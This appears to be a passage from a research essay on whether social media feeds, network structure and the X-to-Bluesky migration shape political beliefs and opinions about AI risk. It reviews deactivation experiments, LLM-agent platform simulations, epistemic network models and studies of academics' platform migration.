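People with a chronological feed still see their friends' posts and the arguments in their groups. Deactivating an account removes these too, so a deactivation experiment tests the effect of everything the platform shows a person.

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such test. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the vote. The rest received $25 to stay off it for one week, so the experiment measured the effect of about five extra weeks off the platform.

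Leaving either platform had effects close to zero on issue polarization, affective polarization, turnout and belief that the election was legitimate. People who left participated less in politics, mainly because they did less online. Leaving Facebook may also have slightly reduced support for Trump, but that estimate did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. People who left Facebook seemed to know less about general news, but they may also have believed fewer of the false stories circulating at the time.

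The surveys could detect small changes in other outcomes. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink report that people who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. So participants are unlikely to have ignored the treatment or answered carelessly.

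Other deactivation studies have had more mixed results. When researchers paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, issue polarization fell but affective polarization did not. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who left Facebook came to view other groups less favourably, according to Budak and colleagues. The loss of news knowledge is more consistent. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being and informational treatments do little to help* reports it again during the 2022 French presidential election.

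### Meta's emergency changes

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) raises a serious objection to the chronological-feed experiment by Guess and colleagues. During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Their experiment compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that Meta was altering at the time, so readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

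Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Facebook data to estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% after election day. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Suppose the chronological feed showed 100 untrustworthy posts and the ranked feed 59. If the emergency changes had lowered the ranked feed's figure by 24% throughout the experiment, ordinary ranking would have shown about 78 (59 / 0.76), a reduction of 22% instead of 41%. This estimate is rough because the drop began nearly six weeks into the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

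Guess and colleagues can answer that their original paper warned that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge this caveat but consider it insufficient because the ranked feed changed during the experiment. They add that platforms, unlike researchers, don't register their plans in advance, so a company that knew it was being studied could improve its algorithm until the study ended.

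The objection weakens the finding about exposure more than the findings about attitudes. If ordinary ranking polarizes people, the emergency changes might have hidden that effect in the chronological-feed experiment. But in the other two feed experiments both groups had ranked feeds, so the changes presumably reached both. The deactivation experiment also found no effect on polarization, and it ended the day after the election, just as the share of untrustworthy content began to fall.

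Meta's involvement also raises a broader concern about which experiments were never run. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) cites Michael Wagner, a professor who was assigned to evaluate the collaboration. Wagner called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. His criticism is not a reason to distrust the experiments that were completed.

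### What a null result leaves open

In these experiments, changing volunteers' feeds for three months, or removing them for about five weeks, had little effect on political attitudes in late 2020. Whether years of use have an effect depends largely on how long each small change lasts. Suppose a ranked feed shifts an opinion by 0.01 standard deviations every three months, too little for these experiments to detect. If nothing fades, the total after five years is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. If half of the accumulated shift fades every three months, the total never exceeds 0.02.

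Budak and colleagues expect most effects to fade quickly, as they usually do in studies of persuasion. If Gauthier and colleagues' explanation of the null results is right, some effects will last, because an algorithm changes whom people follow and they still follow those accounts after it is switched off. Most participants in the Meta experiments had used the platforms for years, so any such change had already happened. Nyhan and colleagues tested whether effects differed by how long people had been on Facebook and found no difference, which is some evidence against this explanation. But they had few ways to study new users, and they recommend experiments on them.

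In Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers*, Joshua Tucker, one of the project's leaders, says the study might have given a different answer if it had run for two years instead of three months, or during a quieter period. In the autumn of 2020, Americans were hearing about the election from many sources. Political posts also made up only about 7% of the median user's Facebook feed.

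Three months is long enough for some effects, since Piccardi and colleagues changed feelings towards the opposing party in ten days by moving hostile posts up or down in X feeds. The Facebook experiments may have changed too little of the material that matters. Nyhan and colleagues' treatment, for example, cut uncivil content only from 3.15% of views to 2.81%.

Measures of polarization can also miss some kinds of influence, because a feed that moved everyone in the same direction could leave polarization unchanged. If a platform raised the average P(doom) of both Democrats and Republicans from 5% to 10%, a survey of issue polarization would show no effect.

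Each experiment changed what only a tiny, scattered share of users saw, while their friends, newspapers and politicians carried on as before. This limitation is the hardest to remove. Allcott and colleagues note that removing Facebook for everyone could change how people get information and what the news media cover. Experiments on individuals can't measure these society-wide effects, and Williams concedes that nobody can remove the platforms from a whole society for years to measure them.

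### What the sceptics would expect for AI risk

Neither Williams nor Budak and colleagues discuss beliefs about AI, but their arguments suggest predictions. Public concern should rise or fall after events that people hear about everywhere, such as a striking new model, layoffs at a large employer or an accident. Elite cues should matter too. If a leading Republican called for a pause in AI development, Republican support for one should grow among both X users and people who have never used it. Once researchers account for age, education and politics, users and non-users of a platform should give similar answers about AI risk.

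Removing reshares or leaving Facebook did, however, make people less informed about current events, even though their political loyalties stayed the same. People's AI timelines depend partly on such information. Someone who misses a few months of announcements may expect human-level AI later than she otherwise would, because she hasn't heard what the newest systems can do. Even without persuading anyone, platforms might therefore affect timelines more than they affect feelings about political parties.

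In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) used a method that would suit a study of beliefs about AI. They repeatedly surveyed two panels of Americans, one during the 2020 election and the other during the COVID-19 pandemic. In each survey, participants judged whether claims from widely shared news stories were true. Software recorded how much time 624 people in the first panel and 1,010 in the second spent on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram.

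Participants' accuracy averaged about 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues compared different people, and the same person at times of heavier and lighter use. Recorded use of the four platforms studied had no significant relation to accuracy.

Researchers could use a similar panel to ask people every month for their P(doom), timelines and support for a pause, and to test what they know about current AI. Sceptics of algorithmic influence would expect a major model release to shift the answers of heavy X users and non-users by similar amounts. Li and colleagues caution that time spent on a platform doesn't show what people saw there. The study would therefore also need to record which posts about AI appeared on participants' screens, since someone could watch ten hours of football clips without seeing the argument about extinction.

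Even if users' and non-users' beliefs changed together, the sceptics could still be wrong, because warnings on X also reach non-users through the press. Researchers would have to compare stories that spread widely on X but got little press coverage with stories that got heavy press coverage but little attention on X. If only the stories with heavy press coverage changed people's answers, the sceptics would have a much stronger case.

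Researchers could test a platform's direct effect on its users by paying a random group to leave X, or to use only its chronological feed, and asking about AI before and after. If worry about AI on a 100-point scale has a standard deviation of 30 points, they would need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, far fewer than the Meta experiments recruited. Following some participants for a year, and including people who had just opened an account, would show whether small effects fade or accumulate.

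## The case that the shape of the network matters most

Both sides of the dispute over ranking ask how a platform affects a reader by reordering her feed. Scholars who hold the third view look instead at the links between people, including how many rely on the same sources and whether they trust those sources. On this view, a community could split into camps, or agree on a mistake, whether or not an algorithm ranks its posts.

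To test the effect of a network's shape directly, researchers would have to run and compare many separate platforms, not just change individual feeds. Most of the evidence therefore comes from computer simulations and mathematical models, none of which deals with AI risk.

### Camps on a bare platform

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a very simple platform with 500 simulated users. Each user had a persona drawn from a US election survey, with an age, income, religion, party and interests, and the language model GPT-4o-mini chose the user's actions. At each of 10,000 steps, the program picked a random user, who could write a post about a news story, repost someone else's post or follow another user. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from strangers.

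The follow network split along party lines, with about 92% of links joining users from the same camp. Attention was also very unequal. A tenth of the users had at least 75% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts got 90% of the reposts. Strong partisans had slightly more followers than moderates, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship explained about 1% of the variation in follower numbers.

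Larooij and Törnberg attribute these results to a feedback loop. When a user reposts something, her followers see the original author, and some start following that author. People tend to repost posts that stir their emotions or suit their side, so each repost adds links to accounts already popular on their side.

The researchers then tried six remedies, in stronger forms than a commercial platform would likely adopt. The table shows the average of five runs for each.

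| Change to the platform | Followers of the most popular user | Separation into camps | Advantage of strong partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | 92% of links within a camp | Slight |
| Strangers' posts appear newest first | 56 | No improvement | Larger |
| Posts with few reposts get priority | 132 | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Posts from the other party get priority | 188 | Little change | Little change |
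| Empathetic, well-reasoned posts get priority | 168 | 87% of links within a camp | Much smaller |
| Repost and follower counts are hidden | 190 | Little change | Little change |
| Biographies are hidden | 192 | Little change | Little change |

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. Their basic platform doesn't quite support this, because it filled half of each timeline with strangers' posts that had already drawn many reposts, which is a crude form of engagement ranking. The chronological version is a better test because it removed that ranking. Attention became much less concentrated, so ranking had created much of the inequality in this simulation. The camps remained because they came from users' own choices of whom to follow.

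### Whether simulated users behave like people

One objection is that GPT-4o-mini may have been reproducing a stereotype. A language model told that a user is a Republican from Texas may have that user follow other Republicans more reliably than a real Texas Republican would.

There is good evidence of this bias. *LLMs generate structurally realistic social networks but overestimate political homophily* (2024) reports that a language model asked to create social networks linked people by politics more than real-world measures justify. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026) gave five models personas from a US survey and asked each persona to choose friends. Three of the models separated Democrats from Republicans more than the survey's respondents did when they described their own friends and families. The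 other two mainly gave everyone too few Republican friends. The comparison with families is imperfect, though, because people don't choose their relatives, and real follow networks may well be more partisan than the circles respondents described.

Simulated people also differ from real ones in ways hard to correct for. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), language models changed their beliefs more than human participants and conformed more to their peers, but relied less on similarity when choosing those peers. Small details of a simulation can also affect its results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), models played a repeated game in which players cooperate or betray each other. Changing only the format of the persona, for instance from prose to a table, shifted one model's rate of cooperation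 by up to 76 percentage points and another's by just 1.

Larooij and Törnberg repeated their basic simulation with two other language models and got the same broad pattern, although all three models may share the same bias. They present their findings as a starting point. They had called weak validation a key problem of such simulations in an earlier review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025).

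Some simulations do match human behaviour. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, put news posts into the feeds of 13,835 simulated X users, and engagement with news rose, as it had in an experiment with people. But this comparison tests what users click on, and gives little evidence about whom they follow. The same simulation gives some support to the first view, that ranking matters. News made up 7.6% of the users' actions when two added news posts appeared at random positions, and 40.8% when they appeared at or near the top.

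A stronger reply to the objection comes from a simulation that uses no language model. *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (Törnberg, 2026) spread 2,000 simple agents at random across 20 communities. Each agent held one of two fixed opinions. In each round, an agent met ten random members of its community. If no more than one of them agreed with it, the agent moved to another community, chosen blindly.

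Under that rule, agents tolerate a lot of disagreement, yet the communities became almost completely uniform. In an evenly mixed community, the chance that at most one of ten random members agrees with an agent is 11/1,024, or about 1%. Over 50 rounds, this gives each agent a 42% chance of leaving at least once. Once chance departures have made one opinion slightly more common, agents in the minority become more likely to leave, and each departure makes the next more likely.

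Törnberg then added a filter that showed agents more of the other agents who agreed with them, and the communities stayed more mixed. This follows almost directly from the settings, because an agent who is sure to meet two allies out of ten never has a reason to leave. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that personalized feeds always drive people apart.

A little evidence also comes from real users. On the Reddit forum r/MensRights, members whose language was furthest from the group's average had a 20% chance of quitting, compared with 13.5% for those closest to it, though they may have quit because they were bored rather than because they were outnumbered. Törnberg's mechanism fits Reddit's separate communities better than X's single shared space, but it might also apply to people who leave a whole platform, such as some academics who moved to Bluesky.

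The network and the algorithm are hard to separate. *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026) describes a model in which recommending posts from people with similar opinions produces homophily. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, the algorithm also changed the network, as users of the For You feed began to follow accounts it had shown them. Following an account matters less on TikTok, which bases its recommendations on users' interests (Meßmer and Degeling, *Auditing Recommender Systems*, 2023). The network view therefore applies best to X and Bluesky, where AI researchers talk to one another, and least to TikTok, where much of the public may hear about AI.

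### How a community learns from its own experiments

Camps affect what people see, but neither simulation tracked whether anyone changed their mind. For that, researchers use models in which people learn from evidence. The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published an influential one in 1998, and philosophers of science later applied it to research communities. In a medical version, it works like this:

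1. Doctors have an old treatment that they know works half the time, and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with her own estimate of the probability that the new one is better.
2. In each round, every doctor uses the treatment she thinks is better and counts how many patients recover.
3. She sees her own results and those of the colleagues she has links to, and updates her estimate by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.
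4. The next round begins with the new estimates.

Doctors learn something useful only when they use the new treatment, because everyone already knows how well the old one works. If all the doctors give up on the new treatment, they learn nothing more about it and never return to it.

Bala and Goyal modelled an endless line of people who each see only their two neighbours. Under mild assumptions about people's starting opinions, the population always finds the better option. If everyone also watches the same small group, a "royal family", a run of bad luck in that group can mislead the entire population. The royal family is comparable to a few star accounts that everyone in a field follows.

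### When more sharing leads to the wrong answer

Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives an example with four researchers. The new treatment is better, but an experiment on it has a 40% chance of a discouraging result. If the treatment were worse, that chance would be 60%. A discouraging result therefore multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

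Researchers C and D start out above 0.5, so they test the new treatment, and both have bad luck. The table shows how likely each researcher then thinks it is that the new treatment is better.

| Researcher | At the start | If everyone shares results | If nobody shares results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

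There is a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance that both experiments go badly. If they do and everyone shares results, all four estimates fall below 0.5 and the group permanently abandons the better treatment. If nobody shares, D's estimate is still above 0.5, so she runs another experiment. That experiment has a 60% chance of going well, which would return her estimate to 0.66. If B hears of that one success, her own estimate rises from 0.49 to 0.59 and she begins testing too.

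Zollman then simulated groups of different sizes, thousands of times each. Groups in which everyone saw all the results reached the truth less often than groups arranged in a ring, where each member saw only two neighbours' results, because the same unlucky results could mislead everyone at once. When the fully connected groups did reach the truth, they got there much faster. Among all possible networks of up to six people, denser ones tended to be faster and less reliable. Having one very well-connected member had no separate effect, so star accounts may do less harm than Bala and Goyal's royal family suggests.

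Work in other fields also suggests that more communication is not always better. Angere and Olsson (2016) review four studies, from disciplines including social psychology and economics, in which dense links made groups perform worse.

But Zollman's result holds only under narrow conditions. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner varied the model's settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2016) and found that having fewer links helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that the two options are nearly equal, each researcher collects little data and the community is small.

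Suppose each doctor gives the better treatment to ten patients, and a result is misleading if fewer than half of them recover. If the treatment works 50.1% of the time, about 37% of results are misleading. At 60% this falls to 17%, and at 80% to under 1%. With 100 patients per doctor and a 60% success rate, it is about 2%. When misleading results are that rare, a community hardly ever gets enough of them at once to give up on the better treatment, so cutting links only slows the community down. Rosenstock and colleagues call reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation" for real research communities.

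### How honest researchers form camps

In all of these runs, the community ends up agreeing on an answer, right or wrong. But the debate about AI risk has gone on for years without agreement. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) show how a small change to Bala and Goyal's model can produce lasting disagreement among people who all want the truth and report their results honestly.

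Their real-life example is Lyme disease. Some doctors think it can persist for years and needs long courses of antibiotics, while most think the patients treated this way have other conditions. Both groups want to help, and both can read the same studies. But the majority regards the minority as quacks, and the minority suspects its critics of serving industry.

In the model, a researcher trusts a colleague's report less the further apart their estimates are. Let E be the reported result, H the hypothesis that the new treatment is better, and c the researcher's confidence that the report is true. Her new estimate is

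new P(H) = c × P(H if E happened) + (1 − c) × P(H if E did not happen)

Philosophers call this Jeffrey's rule, and it is a way to learn from uncertain evidence. Her confidence depends on d, the distance between the two estimates, and on m, which sets how quickly trust falls with distance:

c = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E))

P(E) is the probability she gave to that result before hearing of it. If the two researchers agree exactly, d is 0, c is 1, and she accepts the report in full. Once d × m reaches 1, c equals P(E) and her estimate does not change.

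Suppose m is 2, so that researchers ignore anyone whose estimate is more than 0.5 from their own. A believer with an estimate of 0.60 tests the new treatment on ten patients, and seven recover. If the treatment's true success rate is either 60% or 40%, this is strong evidence for the higher rate. A sceptic at 0.30 who fully trusted the report would move to 0.68. O'Connor and Weatherall calculate that, because of the 0.30 gap between them, she has only 46% confidence in the report and moves to 0.45. The table continues their example with a second, equally good result and adds a separate case in which the sceptic starts at 0.20.

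| | Believer | Sceptic starting at 0.30 | Sceptic starting at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After the first result | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| After the second result | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The two sceptics' starting opinions differ by 0.10, which is enough to determine whether they ever learn the truth. The milder sceptic ends just above 0.5, so she will start testing the new treatment herself, and she trusts her own results completely. The firmer sceptic moves only to 0.27, while the believer jumps to 0.88. Because their opinions are now 0.61 apart, the firmer sceptic will ignore everything the believer reports from then on. She uses the old treatment, so she has no results of her own that could change her mind.

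O'Connor and Weatherall ran the model 1,000 times for each combination of settings, with communities of 2 to 20 researchers. Overall, half of the runs ended in stable camps, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the wrong answer. These shares depend on the chosen settings, and a single permanent dissenter made a run count as polarized. The main pattern is firmer than these shares. Camps formed more often, and more people ended up wrong, when trust fell faster with distance. At m = 1, where nobody ignores anyone completely, lasting camps never formed, but agreement took two to three times as long as with full trust. In later simulations in *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023), discounting neighbours' evidence also delayed convergence on the truth.

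Every researcher in O'Connor and Weatherall's model had a link to every other, so the camps formed even though everyone received the same data. This counts against the view that the follow network causes such camps. One possible reply is that trust forms a second network, in which links weaken as people's beliefs diverge. But a platform like Bluesky, which can suggest whom to follow, has no setting for whom users believe, so it controls the trust network much less directly.

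Mistrust is sometimes justified. O'Connor and Weatherall point to the tobacco industry, which set up a research committee in 1954 to spread misleading results. In other models with such a biased source, communities do better when their members can discount it. Someone who doubts a reassuring study from an AI company, or a frightening one from a campaign group, may be acting sensibly. Mistrust becomes a problem when people judge a source only by whether it agrees with them.

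### What carries over to AI risk

The doctors in these models count recoveries every round. Nobody can build superhuman AI ten times and count how often it causes a catastrophe, and if a forecast of extinction came true, it would be too late to learn from it. So the feedback that helped pull 40% of O'Connor and Weatherall's communities towards the truth is weak or missing for estimates of P(doom).

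Forecasts of AI timelines get more feedback. If someone predicts that AI will manage some task by the end of next year, the public can check by then whether the prediction was right. New evidence also arrives whatever the sceptics believe, because AI companies keep releasing new models. Zollman notes that a community gets stuck on a wrong belief only if its members' doubts stop new evidence from arriving, so the Zollman effect is an unlikely cause of mistaken timelines.

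It is a better fit for decisions about what to study. Suppose a discouraging result about a promising safety method spreads across X in an afternoon, and the few teams working on the method all drop it. If the result was a fluke, nobody will find out. AI safety research is probably hard enough to meet Rosenstock and colleagues' condition, and some of its specialities are small. Even so, the risk is a poor reason to share less, because researchers also need to hear about methods that really do fail.

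For P(doom) itself, the closest models are older ones in which people exchange opinions without any evidence. In one that Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause published in 2002, people repeatedly average their own opinion with all those within a certain distance of it. If six people start with a P(doom) of 2%, 5%, 8%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and each listens to anyone within 15 percentage points, three settle at 5% and three at 40% after two rounds. If they listened to anyone within 50 points, all six would settle at 22.5% after one round.

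Nobody in this example has learned anything about AI, so the group that agrees on 22.5% has no better claim to be right than either camp. When researchers on X converge on a figure, their agreement may reflect whom they listen to. These models can't establish whether forecasters really do adopt one another's estimates.

The finding about mistrust carries over best. Camps form in models with and without evidence, as long as people stop listening to those whose beliefs are far from their own. But the models show only that this could happen, which *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), a related study of researchers who want to fit in with their peers, calls a "how-possibly" result. Real disputes about AI may be more prone to camps than the models, because O'Connor and Weatherall's simulated researchers agree on what each result would mean. When an AI system deceives its testers, one researcher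 may see an early sign of disaster and another an artificial test, and both will leave the discussion more confident.

If mistrust is the main cause, showing people more posts from the other side will do little. Larooij and Törnberg found little effect when they gave such posts priority, as did Nyhan and colleagues when they reduced like-minded posts in the feeds of real Facebook users. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking independent researchers to review the evidence, hoping that each side will trust people whose views are closer to its own. In their model, the firmer sceptic at 0.27 ignores the believer at 0.97 but would still listen to someone at 0.50. The equivalent on X would be a researcher with a middling P(doom) whom both camps follow.

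## Has moving between platforms split the AI debate?

Since Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in October 2022, many academics and artists have opened accounts on Bluesky, and some people who work on AI complain that the debate has split, with AI's builders on X and its critics on Bluesky. A researcher whom both camps trust can bridge them only if both still see her posts.

A split like this could arise because people who already disagreed moved to different platforms, or because people changed their minds after moving. Suppose 1,000 people discuss AI on X, of whom 800 give a P(doom) of 20% and 200 give 5%, for an average of 17%. If the 200 move to Bluesky, the average on X rises to 20% and the average on Bluesky is 5%, although nobody has changed their mind. Now suppose all 1,000 start at 20%, and the 200 who move come down to 5% after a year among people who laugh at talk of extinction. The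 averages end up the same in both cases, so comparing the two platforms afterwards can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Which academics moved

The best evidence on who moved comes from Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2026), in *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*. They searched all 16.7 million accounts that existed on Bluesky in December 2024 for 276,431 academics with Twitter accounts, and found that 18% had opened a Bluesky account. Only 53% of the academics they found used the same handle on both sites, so their software also compared names and profile descriptions. In tests, the first stage of the search missed about one true match in eight, so the real share was probably a little higher.

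The share of academics who moved from Twitter to Bluesky varied widely by field: 13.3% in medicine and health, 14.6% in the physical sciences, 15.7% in engineering and computer science, 26.8% in the social sciences and 31.3% in the arts and humanities. If equal numbers of computer scientists and humanities scholars had been discussing AI on Twitter, these rates would have put about two humanities scholars on Bluesky for every computer scientist. The discussion there could look very different even if nobody had changed their mind.

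Quelle and colleagues also checked whether people who had posted about certain subjects were more likely to move, adjusting for field, gender, Twitter activity and other traits. Artificial intelligence was among the three subjects most strongly tied to moving.

| Subject of at least one post | Difference in the chance of joining Bluesky |
|---|---|
| Twitter itself | +5.2 percentage points |
| Affirmative action | +4.7 |
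| Artificial intelligence | +4.7 |
| Abortion rights | +3.5 |
| Hobbies and crafts | +2.2 |
| Cooking and recipes | +1.7 |
| Economic growth | −0.9 |

The third row can't show whether critics of AI left X, because Quelle and colleagues counted an academic as having posted about AI if a single tweet contained a term such as "machine learning" or "ChatGPT", whatever the tweet said about it. A philosopher warning of extinction, an illustrator angry about stolen drawings and an engineer announcing a new model would all have counted the same way. Quelle and colleagues sometimes describe these topics as positions that people had expressed, but a keyword search identifies only the topic. They collected the tweets in January 2023, only two months after the release of ChatGPT, so most of the posts must predate the current argument.

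In *User Migration and Community Conflict Surrounding Generative AI*, Chen, Chujyo and colleagues mention reports that some X users with negative views of generative AI moved to Bluesky, and they classify the stance of AI posts on Bluesky. In their account, people's choices about whom to interact with then harden the opposition between communities. But measuring whether users sorted themselves by opinion would require knowing what the movers thought of AI before they left and comparing them with the people who stayed.

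### Did people follow their friends?

Friends often joined Bluesky within days of each other. This could be influence, where one person's move prompts the next, or homophily, where similar people react separately to the same news. Quelle and colleagues separated the two using the suspension of X in Brazil, which the country's Supreme Court ordered on 30 August 2024. About 7% of the Brazilian academics in the study joined Bluesky over the next 30 days, compared with 0.37% of the academics in the study overall.

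Brazil's ban didn't stop anyone outside the country from using X, so if academics elsewhere moved because of it, the most likely reason is that people they knew had moved. To test this, Quelle and colleagues compared academics outside Brazil who followed no Brazilians, a few, or four or more. The groups had been joining Bluesky at similar rates before the ban. Afterwards, those who followed four or more Brazilians became over 7% more likely to join than those who followed none, and two thirds of the increase came in the first week.

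To study influence over the whole two years, the researchers paired each academic whose contact had just joined with a similar academic whose contacts had not. They matched people on field, country, posting habits, the make-up of their networks and many other traits. Someone whose contact had joined the day before was more than twice as likely to join that day as their match, and the effect faded within a week. The researchers estimated that influence explained 55.8% of the moves among people with a contact who had just joined, and homophily explained the other 44.2%. If the matching missed any similarities between contacts, the estimate for influence would be too high.

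Influence can spread in two ways. In simple contagion, each contact who moves adds a separate chance that you will move too. If that chance is 1% a day, three contacts who have moved give you a daily chance of 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. In complex contagion, you stay until enough of your contacts have moved. With a threshold of 15%, someone who follows 200 people moves once 30 of them have. Researchers often expect complex contagion when people have a lot to lose by changing, as they seem to when moving means leaving an audience behind.

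Quelle and colleagues simulated both processes on the real Twitter network and trained software to recognize the pattern each one leaves. The software classified 63.6% of the real moves as simple contagion and 3.6% as complex contagion. Another 31.8% came in bursts after events such as the November 2024 US election, and the rest looked spontaneous. The exact shares are uncertain because the software made a fair number of mistakes even on simulated moves. In a separate test, people with many connections tended to move first, which also suggests that a single contact is enough to prompt a move.

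This study is about how the decision to open an account spread, not how opinions about AI did. But the moves could still have sorted people by their opinions about AI by accident. For example, a historian might leave X because she dislikes Musk. If some of her friends follow her to Bluesky, and most of them happen to think AI is overhyped, Bluesky gains a cluster of AI sceptics even though none of them moved because of AI.

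### Most movers kept a foot in both places

Quelle and colleagues think the move spread by simple contagion because moving was so easy. Most people didn't have to choose between platforms, since they could keep accounts on several at once (multi-homing). By early 2025, only 18.6% of the academics who had joined Bluesky had deleted their X accounts. About 67% of those who had joined were still active on X, meaning their accounts were neither deleted nor dormant. The figure was about 61% for academics who had never joined Bluesky, who were less keen X users to begin with.

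A survey of scientists on Bluesky had very different results. According to PsyPost, only 11% still actively used X and nearly 40% had deleted their X accounts. But the respondents were already using Bluesky, and those who liked it were probably the most willing to respond. Quelle and colleagues counted everyone who opened an account, including people who tried Bluesky only briefly. The survey may well be more accurate for committed Bluesky users.

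People who read both platforms make a complete split in the AI debate less likely, because they can carry arguments from one to the other. But we don't know how many people do this. Counting the people active on both platforms wouldn't measure it, since an academic might announce her papers on both and argue about AI on only one.

### What people say about AI on each platform

*AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)* (Brooks and Dupuis, 2025) examines what people post. Brooks started with about 50 X accounts that he considered good on AI, used data on who follows whom to find other influential accounts, and dropped organizations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers. A language model then used about 400,000 tweets to summarize the views of the top 740 or so accounts, and Brooks grouped the summaries into five worldviews.

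| Group | What its members tend to believe | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic safety establishment | AI could be catastrophic within 5 to 10 years, but good engineering and governance can manage the danger | Safety institutes, tests for dangerous abilities, outside audits |
| High P(doom)ers | Superintelligent AI kills everyone by default | An immediate international moratorium |
| Frontier capability maximizers | More computing power and better algorithms will produce human-level AI, and developers can fix safety problems as they go | Rapid building and release |
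| Open-source democratizers | A few closed companies controlling AI is itself a major danger | Freely available models, with rules for uses and not for the technology |
| Paradigm skeptics | Current models lack basic parts of intelligence and won't reach human level | Attention to present harms such as bias |

The number of groups and the borders between them depend heavily on the method, and different starting accounts might have produced a different list. Still, the table makes it hard to conclude that critics have abandoned X. In late 2025, people who expected AI to cause human extinction, people who thought the idea was silly and people building AI systems were all posting there. The analysis doesn't show how often they read one another's posts.

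Dupuis compared Bluesky with Truth Social, the platform that Donald Trump's media company launched, treating them as rough stand-ins for the American left and right. A language model extracted about 34,000 claims from 10,000 AI posts on each site and rated how positive or negative each claim was. Dupuis reported that 64% of the Bluesky claims were "very negative" about AI, compared with 15% on Truth Social.

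That figure is doubtful. A commenter, Jonny Spicer, noted that the chart above it seemed to show 64% of Bluesky claims as "somewhat negative" and only 15% as "very negative". On his reading, Truth Social had the larger share of very negative claims. Dupuis agreed that this was worth pointing out and called the work "fairly low-effort and exploratory", with poor data from Truth Social in particular. He was much more confident that Bluesky had hardly any positive posts about AI, because he had searched for some by hand and struggled to find them. The 64% therefore shouldn't be quoted as a measure of strong hostility, but the shortage of positive posts is probably real.

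In their negative posts, Bluesky users mostly described AI as hype, a bubble or "slop", and mostly ridiculed worries about catastrophe. Some Truth Social users took superintelligence seriously and cited well-known doomers in good faith. A person can detest AI and still put the probability of catastrophe close to zero, so a count of negative posts would overstate how much Bluesky users worry about catastrophe. Users of both platforms distrusted big technology companies and feared surveillance and faked media.

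*Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues, 2025) found much less feeling of any kind about AI. The researchers collected all activity on the site from December 2024 to May 2025 and used a language model to judge the stance of each user in the AI discussion from up to ten posts. The model rated 72% of these users neutral, 27% on one side and 2% on the other. On the Trump administration, only 17% were neutral and 82% were opposed.

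These results can fit with Dupuis's. He counted claims, many of which could have come from a few prolific critics, while Salloum and colleagues counted people. Their model also tended to label people who shared plain headlines as neutral, and they only spot-checked its labels. Among the users who took a side, about 93% (27 out of 29) took the same one. They were probably critics, which would leave very few enthusiasts. The data are rough, but my best reading of the two analyses together is that most people who shared AI posts on Bluesky had no obvious stance, and nearly all of those who had one were on the same side.

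Salloum and colleagues also suggest that polarization may now be greater between platforms than within them. If people with opposite politics use different sites, each site can look calm and united while the public remains as divided as before. This plausibly describes opinion about Trump or Musk, whom hardly anyone on Bluesky supported. It fits opinion about AI less well, because many users were neutral and many kinds of opinion remained on X.

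### Separate circles inside Bluesky

Many newcomers to Bluesky begin with a starter pack, a list of recommended accounts that any user can create and others can follow with one click. Adleyba and Varol (2026), in *Who Belongs Together?*, cite an estimate that, at their peak, packs produced up to 43% of all new follows in a day. They studied 2,718 packs and found that members of the same pack posted about more similar subjects than people in different packs on the same broad topic, and were more likely to follow each other. A newcomer who picks a pack of AI critics may therefore see different posts than one who picks a pack of machine-learning engineers.

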